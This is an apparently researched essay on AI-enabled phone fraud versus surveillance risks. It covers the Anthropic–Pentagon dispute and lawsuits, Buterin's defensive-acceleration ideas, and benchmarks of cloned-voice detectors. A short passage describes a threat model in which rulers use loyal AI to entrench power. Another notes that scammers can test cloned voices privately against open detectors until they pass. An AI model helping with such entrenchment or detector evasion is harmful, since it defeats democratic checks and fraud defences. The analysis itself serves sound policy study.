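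In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

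Amodei refused. He supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He also said the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael offered to acknowledge the existing laws in writing, but not to put a specific ban in the contract. "You have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said. He also argued that one private company should not set the rules for the military and the government. Anthropic replied that the proposed wording would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will.

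Both sides opposed mass surveillance in principle but disagreed about what the term covered. The Decoder, citing a New York Times report, wrote that Michael wanted permission to collect and process commercial data on Americans, including their locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under foreign intelligence law, but wanted a binding promise that Claude would not be used on the commercial data. Civil liberties groups say buying such data without a warrant violates the Constitution, while the government has maintained that it is legal. If the government is right, an "all lawful uses" clause would allow the Pentagon to use AI to analyze all of that data.

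On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. That agreement did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). The government could not rewrite Anthropic's terms by itself, as Forethought said, but it could punish the company and buy from a competitor. A contractual ban on surveillance therefore offers little protection unless every capable supplier insists on it.

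Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She found no reasonable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, and noted that officials had kept negotiating with it after calling it a threat. She also said the department could choose any supplier it liked. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

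Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Two of three judges on the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

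On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label under the 2018 law remains in force, while Lin's ruling has set aside the other label.

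This evidence shows that officials fought hard to keep the option of analyzing purchased data, but it doesn't prove that the Pentagon used or planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic and the Pentagon each feared that the other would have unchecked control of Claude. The Pentagon's complaint also has merit, because nobody elected Anthropic and a company that can veto military operations has too much power.

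### Reasons to doubt the danger

Democracies have had large surveillance agencies for decades without becoming dictatorships. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Within two years a federal appeals court ruled the program unlawful and Congress voted to end it. This is good evidence that courts and elected politicians can rein in a surveillance program once they know about it.

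But the public found out because an insider leaked the documents, and an agency staffed mostly by AI would have fewer people who could do that. The correction also came after years of secret collection. So past experience with human agencies is less reassuring about automated ones than it first seems.

The courts' record in the Anthropic litigation is similarly mixed. Lin blocked the government's measures while her case was pending and later ruled against them. But in April the appeals court declined to suspend the other label, citing the "active military conflict" with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Judges tend to defer to the executive during wars and emergencies, when a government is also most likely to expand surveillance.

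Supporters of monitoring can also argue that uncontrolled crime endangers democracy, because voters who fear for their lives may willingly give up checks on power. In El Salvador, for example, President Nayib Bukele responded to gang killings in 2022 with emergency powers and mass arrests. He won re-election in 2024 with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution was widely understood to forbid consecutive terms, and his party abolished term limits the following year. A democracy that cannot stop serious misuse of AI might lose its freedoms in the same way.

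Gang murders are much more frightening than phone scams, and fraud losses have not produced a comparable movement in the United States. The argument is stronger for terrorism or a deliberate epidemic. But it supports only monitoring that reduces crime. Bukele's emergency powers are also an example of what critics of monitoring fear.

### Comparing the two risks

A rough comparison multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and by how hard it is to reverse. For a choice about monitoring, the relevant probabilities are changes. Monitoring is worthwhile if

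(fall in probability of misuse × severity × duration) > (rise in probability of abuse × severity × duration) + ordinary costs,

where duration stands in for reversibility, severity is the harm per year, and ordinary costs include equipment, false alarms and lost privacy.

| | Phone fraud | Engineered pandemic | Monitoring used to hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Happens every day | Unknown | Unknown |
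| Severity | Up to $148 billion a year in the US, on the highest estimate given earlier | Possibly billions of deaths | Loss of political freedom for a whole country |
| Reversibility | Society recovers, though some victims do not | Deaths are permanent, but institutions might recover | Possibly none, if rulers no longer need human supporters |

The last entry is Forethought's main reason for concern. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could abandon them. A ruler who had replaced all these people with loyal AI might stay in power indefinitely.

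A hypothetical example shows how a small risk to democracy could outweigh the benefit of preventing fraud. Suppose monitoring prevents a third of the $148 billion in annual US fraud losses, or about $49 billion, and Americans would value the loss of democratic government at $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of national income. If democracy returned after five years, the total loss would be $15 trillion, and monitoring would break even if it added a 1-in-300 chance per year of losing democratic government. If the loss lasted fifty years, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 3,000. Including monitoring's ordinary costs would lower both break-even chances.

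Nobody can measure whether a monitoring system adds a risk of 1 in 300, 1 in 3,000 or practically zero. Too few established democracies have collapsed, and none while advanced AI did most of the monitoring. Rulers who already want to suppress opposition build more surveillance, so it is hard to tell from comparing countries what the surveillance caused. There is also no count of AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate how many of them monitoring would stop. Forethought gives no probability, but it calls the risk of extreme harm "significant" without countermeasures and thinks countermeasures could make it very low.

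The severity figures are no more certain. The $3 trillion is a value judgment, and reasonable people could make it ten times larger or smaller. Multiplying separate estimates also ignores how the two risks affect each other. A terrorist attack might bring an authoritarian to power, and heavy-handed surveillance might create new attackers, as Ćirković fears.

The framework is still useful for comparing designs. A phone that warns its owner about a suspicious call without sending the recording anywhere gives almost no one new power, whereas a national archive of call transcripts, searchable by name, gives its operator a great deal. If both prevent similar amounts of fraud, the phone is the better choice, whatever the exact probability of a coup. The choice is much harder when the threat is a pathogen, because a missed attacker and an abusive government could each do permanent harm.

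## The case for defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, fears that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that anyone powerful enough to prevent them all could become a tyrant. He would rather build technology that makes attacks fail, so that fewer people need watching. He calls this d/acc, or defensive acceleration.

### How the idea developed

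*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to drive it. Buterin agreed that delaying progress does great harm, since better food, sanitation and medicine had greatly lengthened lives over a century that included two world wars. But he thought the direction of progress mattered too, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to a good one. The month the essay appeared, OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive and then taken him back. Buterin counted OpenAI's structure among "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme power and hope they use it wisely.

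The "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" comes from "differential technology development", an older proposal to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin put more weight on democracy and on protection that does not depend on a central authority.

Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explains the combination by removing one part at a time. If everyone speeds up technology without favoring defense, they constantly risk catastrophe, or someone posing as the protector and staying in charge forever. If people favor defense but accept central control, they may end up with Bostrom's "freedom tags". If they try to stop technology altogether, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

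He sorts defenses by whether they protect the physical world ("atoms") or information ("bits"), and then divides each group again.

| Defense | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | Atoms, at large scale | Supplies and internet links that keep working during a war |
| Micro physical | Atoms, at the scale of biology | Air filters, rapid tests, vaccines that local labs can make |
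| Cyber | Bits, where it is easy to agree who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems |
| Info | Bits, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Scam warnings, fact-checks that users with opposing politics both approve |

Buterin says that agreeing on what counts as a scam is harder than agreeing on what counts as hacking, but easier than settling a political controversy.

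### Why Buterin distrusts central control

Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Even a despot could pay attention to only so much, so people far from him kept some freedom, although the distance also let local strongmen rob them. AI may remove this limit on a ruler's attention. *My techno-optimism* notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and suggests that 500 people might one day control a country by similar means. Authoritarian governments can already let a protest happen, identify the participants and quietly go after them later.

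Forethought's report on coups makes a similar argument. Buterin adds that a central authority can cause a disaster without wanting to oppress anybody. His main example is Covid, where he writes that government-funded research may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The first claim is unproven, so the second is the better example. When everyone follows one authority, its mistakes affect everyone. Several independent authorities would probably have made different mistakes, and people could have copied whichever did best.

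He also thinks that easy defense helps free societies survive. He cites Switzerland, where mountains protected an unusually decentralized democracy, and the open Eurasian steppe, which produced no such democracy. Where defense is hard, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. A few chosen cases cannot establish this. Afghanistan's mountains have helped wear down several invaders without producing a liberal government, and good defenses can also protect a local tyrant. A weaker claim, that frightened people are more willing to accept a strongman, fits El Salvador well.

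Buterin also ran nine small polls on social media about central control of AI. He asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years for everyone, or let a single company, government or international body monopolize it with a ten-year head start. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. But people who answer a cryptocurrency developer's polls are probably unusually wary of central authority, so the results are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

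### Which monitoring he accepts

Buterin rejects the freedom tag, and he also worries that badly designed rules for AI companies could lead to know-your-customer checks, surveillance, and secret cooperation between governments and businesses to cut people off from banking.

Yet the future he hopes for is full of sensors. In a story set in 2042, wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media have already detected two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, pocket air testers receive an update that lets them detect it from a single breath. Thousands of devices share their readings, using cryptography to limit the risk of leaks or misuse. An AI assistant on the user's own device recommends the safest restaurants.

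Wastewater sampling can alert a neighborhood to disease without identifying anyone in it. A pocket tester alerts its owner, who decides whether to put on a mask. Outsiders can inspect open-source software to see what it collects. These tools are very different from a camera that reports its wearer to the police. Social media analysis is harder to defend, because software that searches for reports of fever could also search for plans to protest, and publishing the code would not stop an operator from making that change.

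Detection is compatible with d/acc. Its proponents favor systems that look for viruses, malicious programs or fake websites and warn the person in danger instead of an authority.

### What it offers against fraud

Buterin's most direct proposal against fraud concerns cryptocurrency wallets, the programs people use to hold and send digital money. MetaMask, one such wallet, blocks users from visiting sites in its database of scams. Buterin wants wallets, and perhaps browsers, to go much further by default and help users understand what they are about to sign.

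Someone still has to decide which sites are scams, and Buterin accepts that this takes a large and knowledgeable group. A blocklist built into every browser would give its editors real power, though much less than a bank has to freeze an account, provided users could override the blocklist or choose another.

The equivalent for a phone call would be software that analyzed the call on Brightwell's own phone and gave a warning when the caller demanded bail money and secrecy. The two phones could also check each other's identity without analyzing the conversation.

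The approach is weaker once the victim decides to pay. Buterin likes cryptocurrency because people can use it without relying on a third party that might change its rules. But the FBI's freezing team relies on such third parties to stop stolen money. Someone who has sent cryptocurrency to a scammer's private wallet has no bank to ask for a freeze. Buterin also recommends "social recovery" wallets, in which trusted contacts can help an owner regain access, but these do not reverse a payment that the owner approved.

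A related design could help before the payment, by requiring a second relative's approval for any transfer above $5,000. Brightwell would then have had to contact that relative, who could have phoned her daughter, and nobody would have needed to inspect her ordinary spending. The relative could block transfers but couldn't take money. The arrangement would be inconvenient, and a controlling relative could abuse the veto, so account holders should decide for themselves whether to use it.

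Buterin also promotes zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove one fact without revealing anything else. A passport holder could prove she is a unique citizen of a country without showing which one. This could stop a scammer from opening a thousand accounts under false identities, without giving the company a list of its users' names. A real citizen with one account could still lie to Brightwell.

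### When the leading companies provide the defense

Other people use "defensive acceleration" more loosely, for almost any effort to speed up protection. For example, 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on doing good with one's career, promoted a startup program called "def/acc". The program covers founders' living expenses for twelve weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000. It is fairly close to Buterin's idea because it could produce many small companies.

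The phrase can also mean that the leading AI companies should spend much of their computing power on defense. For example, a company might use its strongest unreleased model to search the world's software for flaws. That could protect many people quickly, but they would depend on the company to share what it found. Cotra worries about this dependence on one supplier, and the approach lacks the decentralization that Buterin wants.

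Buterin returned to the problem in November 2026 with *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin 2026), which criticizes a strategy the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". As Buterin describes it, AI companies that take safety seriously would race to get as far ahead as possible. Just before AI became extremely dangerous, they would pause, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals caught up.

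Buterin thinks this amounts to trusting whoever believes they are "the good guys". He uses an old argument of Alexander's against it. Alexander had praised "asymmetric weapons", such as evidence in an honest debate, which work better for people who are in the right. Violence works equally well for everyone, and Buterin argues that a lead in AI does too. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he warns that if several companies follow the plan, each may see the others as the threat. He would spread defensive AI tools widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage. He also suggests splitting a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up) between countries so that nobody can easily control the complete set.

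*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply. He would most like everyone, including governments, to agree to a pause, or failing that, the safety-minded companies to arrange one among themselves. He and Buterin want similar things if cooperation works, but they disagree about what a careful company should do if cooperation might fail. Spreading defensive tools answers Alexander only if those tools work against the most advanced AI, and nobody knows whether they would. Buterin claims only "medium confidence" in his essay's views.

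### Whether scattered defenses can hold

Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on the premise that defenses cannot absorb every attack. For an engineered virus, d/acc has a plausible answer, because protection can work without reaching everybody. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would normally infect six. If air filters block a share *a* of transmission, and masks and staying home block a share *m* of the rest, each person infects

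6 × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *m*) others.

In Buterin's 2042 story, about 60% of people take precautions. If those precautions work perfectly, *m* is 60% and the filters must block a little over 58% of transmission. If the precautions are only 80% effective, *m* falls to 48% and the filters must block about 68%. The reproduction number of six and the 80% are invented for illustration. A surveillance system fails if it misses a single attacker who releases such a virus. But before the outbreak, somebody would have to install the filters in most of the places where people meet.

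A single lapse matters more in computer networks, because one neglected machine can let an attacker into the rest. Ellis (2026) argues in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* that AI is widening the attackers' lead. An attacker can have AI write, test and launch attacks on tens of thousands of targets during a lunch break. A defender may have to wait for a committee's approval, or may be responsible for an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because other software depends on it.

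*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) is more optimistic. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe adds that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for a few years without completely changing how they operate. The small AI-related share of losses reported to the FBI is consistent with this, although the true share is probably higher. Ellis and Saxe disagree mainly about how fast defenders will act. Ellis's example of an old airport computer is a problem for Saxe's argument, because a software fix can't protect a machine that nobody can update.

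The objection that most persuaded Buterin came from critics concerned with AI safety, who told him that AI might match humans within three years and far surpass them three years later, long before the world could build all these defenses. In 2025 he responded with two proposals for slowing the danger.

The first was legal liability, so that people harmed by AI could sue. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Some users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider holding liable the companies that build or offer the AI. He even suggests making people liable if an AI hacks equipment they own and uses it in an attack, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

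The second, which he would support only if liability seemed insufficient, was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The signatures would apply to every device at once, so the bodies could not shut down only one company or exempt an army.

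This is a lot of central control, which supporters of defensive acceleration distrust. Any one of the three bodies could stop most large-scale AI by refusing to sign. The controls are still much narrower than monitoring people, because inspectors would check chips without learning what anyone asked an AI system to do. Buterin expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so the controls would eventually have to cover laptops or stop working. He calls both proposals stopgaps.

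### Defensive tools that can attack

An air filter is hard to use as a weapon, but an AI model that finds software flaws can help attackers as easily as defenders. Buterin admits that some technologies can serve both attack and defense, but says that unclear cases do not discredit the principle of favoring defensive technologies, any more than they discredit the principle of freedom.

That reply supports the principle, but it helps less in deciding whether to release a particular model. EconoTimes reports that Buterin sympathizes with companies that publish their models' weights, because wider access would reduce dependence on a few firms. Saxe also wants American companies to publish more models' weights, though he acknowledges that attackers can remove the safety training from downloaded models and retrain them for hacking. He thinks open models are only a few months behind closed ones.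 He would therefore give the public wide access to the best closed models, with monitoring for abuse, so that defenders can stay ahead.

A lead of a few months is useful if defenders can find and fix the flaws in their software within that time. Developers also have a lasting advantage because they can scan a program before anyone else sees it. Scam detection offers defenders no such advantage, and if the detector is open source, scammers can privately test a cloned voice against it until the voice passes.

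In *d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki asks which supposedly defensive technologies actually reduce harm, and how anyone could measure it. If no one can answer these questions, a company could call almost any AI product defensive.

### Who would pay

Private companies tend to undersupply public goods, such as clean air in a train station, which protects people who never paid for it. Buterin acknowledges that decentralization makes the problem worse, because a company that controls its product can charge for it more easily. His biodefense fund, Balvi, grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, a source of funding that most defensive projects cannot count on.

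Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, in which a central pool of money tops up small donations. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, it gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, whereas a single $100 donation gets it (√100)² = $100. This rewards projects that many people value, but he concedes that it can become a popularity contest. It also rewards a donor who pretends to be 100 people, so even this decentralized method needs some form of identity verification.

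In his newer method, "deep funding", jurors make small comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the rest, and the jurors' answers determine which models count most. He cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000, which suggests that people are bad at judging large totals. Comparing two projects should be easier. Neither method has paid for defenses on a national scale.

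Governments could use taxes to fund defenses such as air filters and software repairs. For these defenses, central funding carries much less risk than central surveillance. Buterin is wary of central planning because the people who control the money may abuse it, but a government can buy air filters or pay for software repairs without learning anything about its citizens. Voters can also see a badly spent budget more easily than misuse of a secret archive of phone calls.

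### Repairing software flaws

AI can already do some of this work. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152. The teams agreed to publish their systems, so a hospital could check its own software without sending anyone its patients' records. But the systems needed language models, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped supply.

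A more urgent case arose in December 2026. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the US government and eight large companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Government agencies had also issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Better encryption is close to an ideal defense by Buterin's standards, because anyone can adopt it and it protects messages without anyone reading them.

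The warning, however, came from a handful of very powerful organizations. Mowshowitz expects AI to crack things in ways people did not foresee, and says some consequences could be terrifying, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. That is a good reason to want a responsible company to find a weakness first, but it also supports Buterin's concern, because a company that finds a way to break encryption could read other people's secrets until it decides to warn them.

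### Where the three positions disagree

People in all three camps want less fraud and no dictatorship, and much of their disagreement is about facts. How often do detectors recognize a cloned voice on an ordinary phone line, and how much do their false alarms harm innocent people? Can verifying callers replace listening to calls? How often do authorities use anti-fraud records for other purposes? Do AI companies stop dangerous users, or do those users switch to models that nobody monitors? Can defenders patch flaws before attackers exploit them? Do legal and technical limits still work when the people running a monitoring system want to get around them?

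## How well detectors recognise cloned voices

A detector on Sharon Brightwell's phone would have had only seconds to identify the sobbing voice as machine-generated. The best commercial detectors now tell cloned voices from real ones almost perfectly on clean recordings. They are less accurate on phone calls, and many of the free models that researchers publish do little better than guessing.

### How a detector works

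Most current detectors start with a large speech model that has learned general patterns of speech from a vast number of recordings. The model cuts the audio into short slices and turns each one into a list of numbers (1,024 for XLS-R, a popular choice). A much smaller program, the classifier, combines these lists and outputs two numbers, one for "fake" and one for "genuine". *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a Microsoft study (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), subtracts the "genuine" number from the "fake" number and halves the result to get a score. If "fake" gets 3 and "genuine" gets −1, the score is 2. A score above the operator's threshold triggers an alarm.

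The classifier learns from labeled examples which clues to use, so even its developers may not know exactly what it relies on. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector whose clues were chosen by hand, which gives some idea of what a classifier might find. Synthetic speech can have the wrong amount of energy at high frequencies, be too smooth, or lack the faint noise that a real microphone adds.

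A classifier can also learn clues unrelated to speech synthesis, such as the length of the silences in one collection of recordings. Delgado and colleagues write that detectors nearly solved many older test collections through such shortcuts. The team removed the silences from its own data to make shortcuts harder to learn.

Whichever clues they use, these detectors do not check whose voice it is.

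### Misses, false alarms and the equal error rate

Researchers usually summarize a detector with its equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where its false positive rate equals its miss rate. A detector with an EER of 5% flags 50 of every 1,000 genuine recordings at that threshold and misses 50 of every 1,000 fakes. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%.

A phone company would probably want far fewer false alarms than that, so it would raise the threshold and accept more misses. The number of extra misses varies widely, as these results for the best all-round detector in the Microsoft study show.

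| Test recordings | EER | Misses at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of public figures found online | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| ASVspoof 5, a research collection that includes deliberate attempts to fool detectors | 3.8% | 33.8% |
| An even mix of seven collections | 4.8% | 15.3% |

The EERs in the first two rows differ by one percentage point, so they don't show that the detector misses more than four times as many fakes in ASVspoof 5 at the stricter threshold.

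The EER also assumes that the operator already knows the threshold at which the two error rates are equal, and finding it takes a set of recordings already labelled as real or fake. A leaderboard that averages the EERs from several collections in effect gives each collection its own threshold, whereas a phone company has to choose one for calls of every kind. Modulate's *Deepfake detection*, a vendor's page, therefore also lists a pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for 14 collections. Some of the leading commercial systems rank differently on the two measures.

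### The Podonos tests

Vendors commonly advertise accuracy of around 99%, measured on recordings they chose themselves. In May 2026 Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, published a common test of 4,524 English clips, half of them genuine and half cloned. It keeps the correct answers private. The first round covered eight systems, of which two scored above 95%. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reported a second round a few weeks later, with 16 systems and four above 95%. Some of its results were:

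| System | False positives | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 2.5% | 1.4% | 98.05% |
| Whispeak | 2.9% | 1.7% | 97.70% |
| Aurigin AI | 1.5% | 5.0% | 96.75% |
| Pindrop | 6.2% | 3.7% | 95.05% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% | 83.53% |
| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% | 71.27% |
| Best of nine open models | 13.4% | 60.8% | 62.89% |

Not every paid detector worked well, since Reality Defender flagged more than half of the genuine clips as fake. But all nine open models, which anyone can download, scored between 47.6% and 62.9%, where guessing would give 50%. One of these models labelled every clip as fake.

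Scores then rose quickly. In a later round, Podonos found an open model that scored above 95%. By the latest update it had tested 28 systems, 13 of which scored above 95%, and Neural Defend had the highest score at 99.93%. If Neural Defend scored all 4,524 clips, it made three mistakes, so its false-alarm and miss rates are each at most about 0.13%.

But three mistakes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A detector that raised no false alarms on 2,262 genuine clips could still wrongly flag about 1 in 750 in the long run, which would be far too many for a company that carries millions of calls a day.

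The clips are also easier to judge than phone calls. Podonos' *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, the project's code page, lists three public sources for the genuine speech, all recordings of people reading sentences or audiobooks aloud. The fakes come from about 25 voice generators. Podonos saved the clips in six common file formats but did not send them through a phone network. Because the clips are public too, a vendor could probably identify many of the genuine ones by matching them with the originals, or might already have trained on them. This weakness in the design does not show that any vendor cheated.

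Some of the testers also have commercial ties to the companies they test. Resemble AI, which led the first two rounds, sells voice generators as well as detectors. It has used Podonos to evaluate one of its generators, Chatterbox, which also produced some of the fakes in the test. Ahmed (2026), Resemble's chief executive, uses the result to advertise the company in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*. Despite these ties, Resemble lost first place once more competitors entered. On DFBench, another leaderboard that uses unseen recordings, Resemble's detector caught 98.9% of fakes but wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine speech, more than double the false-positive rate Podonos measured.

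### A much worse result

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They generated English and Spanish speech with seven recent text-to-speech programs, which read typed words aloud, and three recent voice converters, which make one person's recorded speech sound like another's. They altered each fake in ten ways, such as adding noise, compressing it or changing its speed. They then ran eight published detectors on the whole collection without training them further.

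The best detector had an EER of 28.98%, and four of the eight were at 47% or higher. No detector got below 41% on the fakes from Seed-VC, one of the voice converters. *VoiceWukong* (Yan, Zhao and Wang, 2025) reported similar though less extreme results with English and Chinese fakes from 34 tools. The best of its 12 detectors had an EER of 13.50%, and the rest were above 20%.

Some of the VoxENES figures are hard to interpret because Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes and left the genuine speech clean. Adding loud white noise cut the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 17.4%, although noise should make detection harder. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently, but the noise itself may have given the fakes away. The same flaw could distort results in the other direction. That detector's EER rose to 48.4% when the fakes were compressed as MP3 files,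 and without compressed genuine speech for comparison, it is hard to tell what the detector was reacting to. The unaltered fakes are the fairer test, and the detector's 26.7% EER on them is still very poor.

### Why both results can be true

The two tests conflict much less than their headline numbers appear to, because Sharma and Wang did not test any commercial detectors. The results agree where the tests overlap. A model of the same design as the VoxENES winner, trained on the same ASVspoof 5 data, got only 56.83% right in the Podonos test and flagged 69% of genuine clips at its standard threshold.

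Much of the gap between good and bad detectors comes from their training data. The clearest evidence is in *RTCFake*, for which Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained one detector design separately on each of eight public collections and tested each version on their own new recordings. The equal error rates (EERs) ranged from about 30% to 51%. When they trained the same design on recordings from their own collection, the EER fell to 5.42%.

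Vendors can keep adding fakes from the latest generators to their training data. Ahmed writes that Resemble updates its detector every week or two, while a published research model usually isn't updated after publication. Companies don't seem to rely on methods that others can't reproduce. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector that beat other public systems on a large leaderboard without an elaborate design, mainly because it was trained on data from many sources with varied distortions.

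A detector may become less reliable between updates, when scammers start using a voice generator it wasn't trained on. To examine this, Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, sorted one strong detector's results by the year each generator came out. Errors were fairly low for generators from 2019 to 2022 and rose sharply for those from 2024. The rise was larger for meetings, interviews and social media clips than for people reading aloud.

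A public contest in 2021 showed the same problem. The best entry's error rate fell steadily for 42 days as its developers tuned it. On day 43 the organizers introduced new fakes and new kinds of compression, and the error rate jumped higher than it had been on the first day.

Berisha and colleagues think more data cannot solve this. Recordings vary by device, surroundings, compression method, app, speaking style, language, accent and type of fake. If each of these eight factors had only ten options, there would be 100 million combinations, and one new compression method would add ten million more. An attacker needs to find just one combination that the detector handles badly.

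The multiplication is correct but overstates the problem, because a good detector does not need examples of every combination. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) found that detectors built on large speech models handled unfamiliar fakes better than older designs, and the rise in Podonos scores during 2026 would have been hard to achieve if every new condition needed its own data. Their other argument is harder to answer. As generators improve, some synthetic speech will become indistinguishable from some genuine speech, especially over a bad connection, and no amount of training will enable a detector to tell them apart.

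### What a phone line does to a voice

A scammer can feed a cloned voice directly into a call or play it through a loudspeaker next to the phone. Either way, the sound changes before it reaches the other end. Software may suppress background noise and cancel echoes. A codec, a program that compresses speech for transmission, removes detail that listeners will not miss. Some data packets never arrive, and a traditional phone line cuts everything above 4 kHz. People can still follow the conversation, but the faint traces a detector looks for may be gone. A company that sells voice clones could check its own output before these changes, whereas a phone company or a parent's handset receives only the altered audio.

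Banerjee and colleagues measured a detector's equal error rate (EER) at 1.25% on full-quality audio and 5.05% on speech sent through a simulated phone line. They used different speakers and generators for the two tests, so the phone line may not account for the whole difference. The detector was also trained on every generator used in the tests, so both figures understate the error rate to expect with unfamiliar generators.

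*Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (2025) simulates six codecs and five rates of packet loss because detectors trained on clean audio often do badly on calls. Xue and colleagues sent their recordings through seven real services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. A detector trained only on the original files had an equal error rate of 5.42% on such files and an average of 13.79% after transmission, ranging from 6.79% to 20.40% depending on the service. Training the detector on matching pairs of recordings from before and after transmission lowered the average for transmitted speech to 6.77%, so most of the added error was avoidable, at least for services like these.

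The most realistic evidence comes from the Microsoft study. Eighty people in various countries phoned call center agents, posing as either honest customers or fraudsters and using their own phones and cloning tools of their choice. About half of the 2,263 recordings contained a synthetic voice, and none were used to train the detectors. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best all-round detector caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker.

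Those figures are averages over decisions made after 2 to 15 seconds of speech, which is fast enough to warn somebody during a call. But the callers were pretending to be bank customers. Nobody has shown that the detector would do as well on a scam call in which a sobbing "daughter" says one sentence and then hands the phone to a "lawyer".

Delgado and colleagues also found that training on realistic calls helped more than using a bigger model. A detector with 3.55 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) caught 89.4% of the fakes that were fed in directly, slightly more than a model about ninety times its size. The larger model did much better on fakes played through loudspeakers. The smaller one could run on the user's own phone, which matters for privacy.

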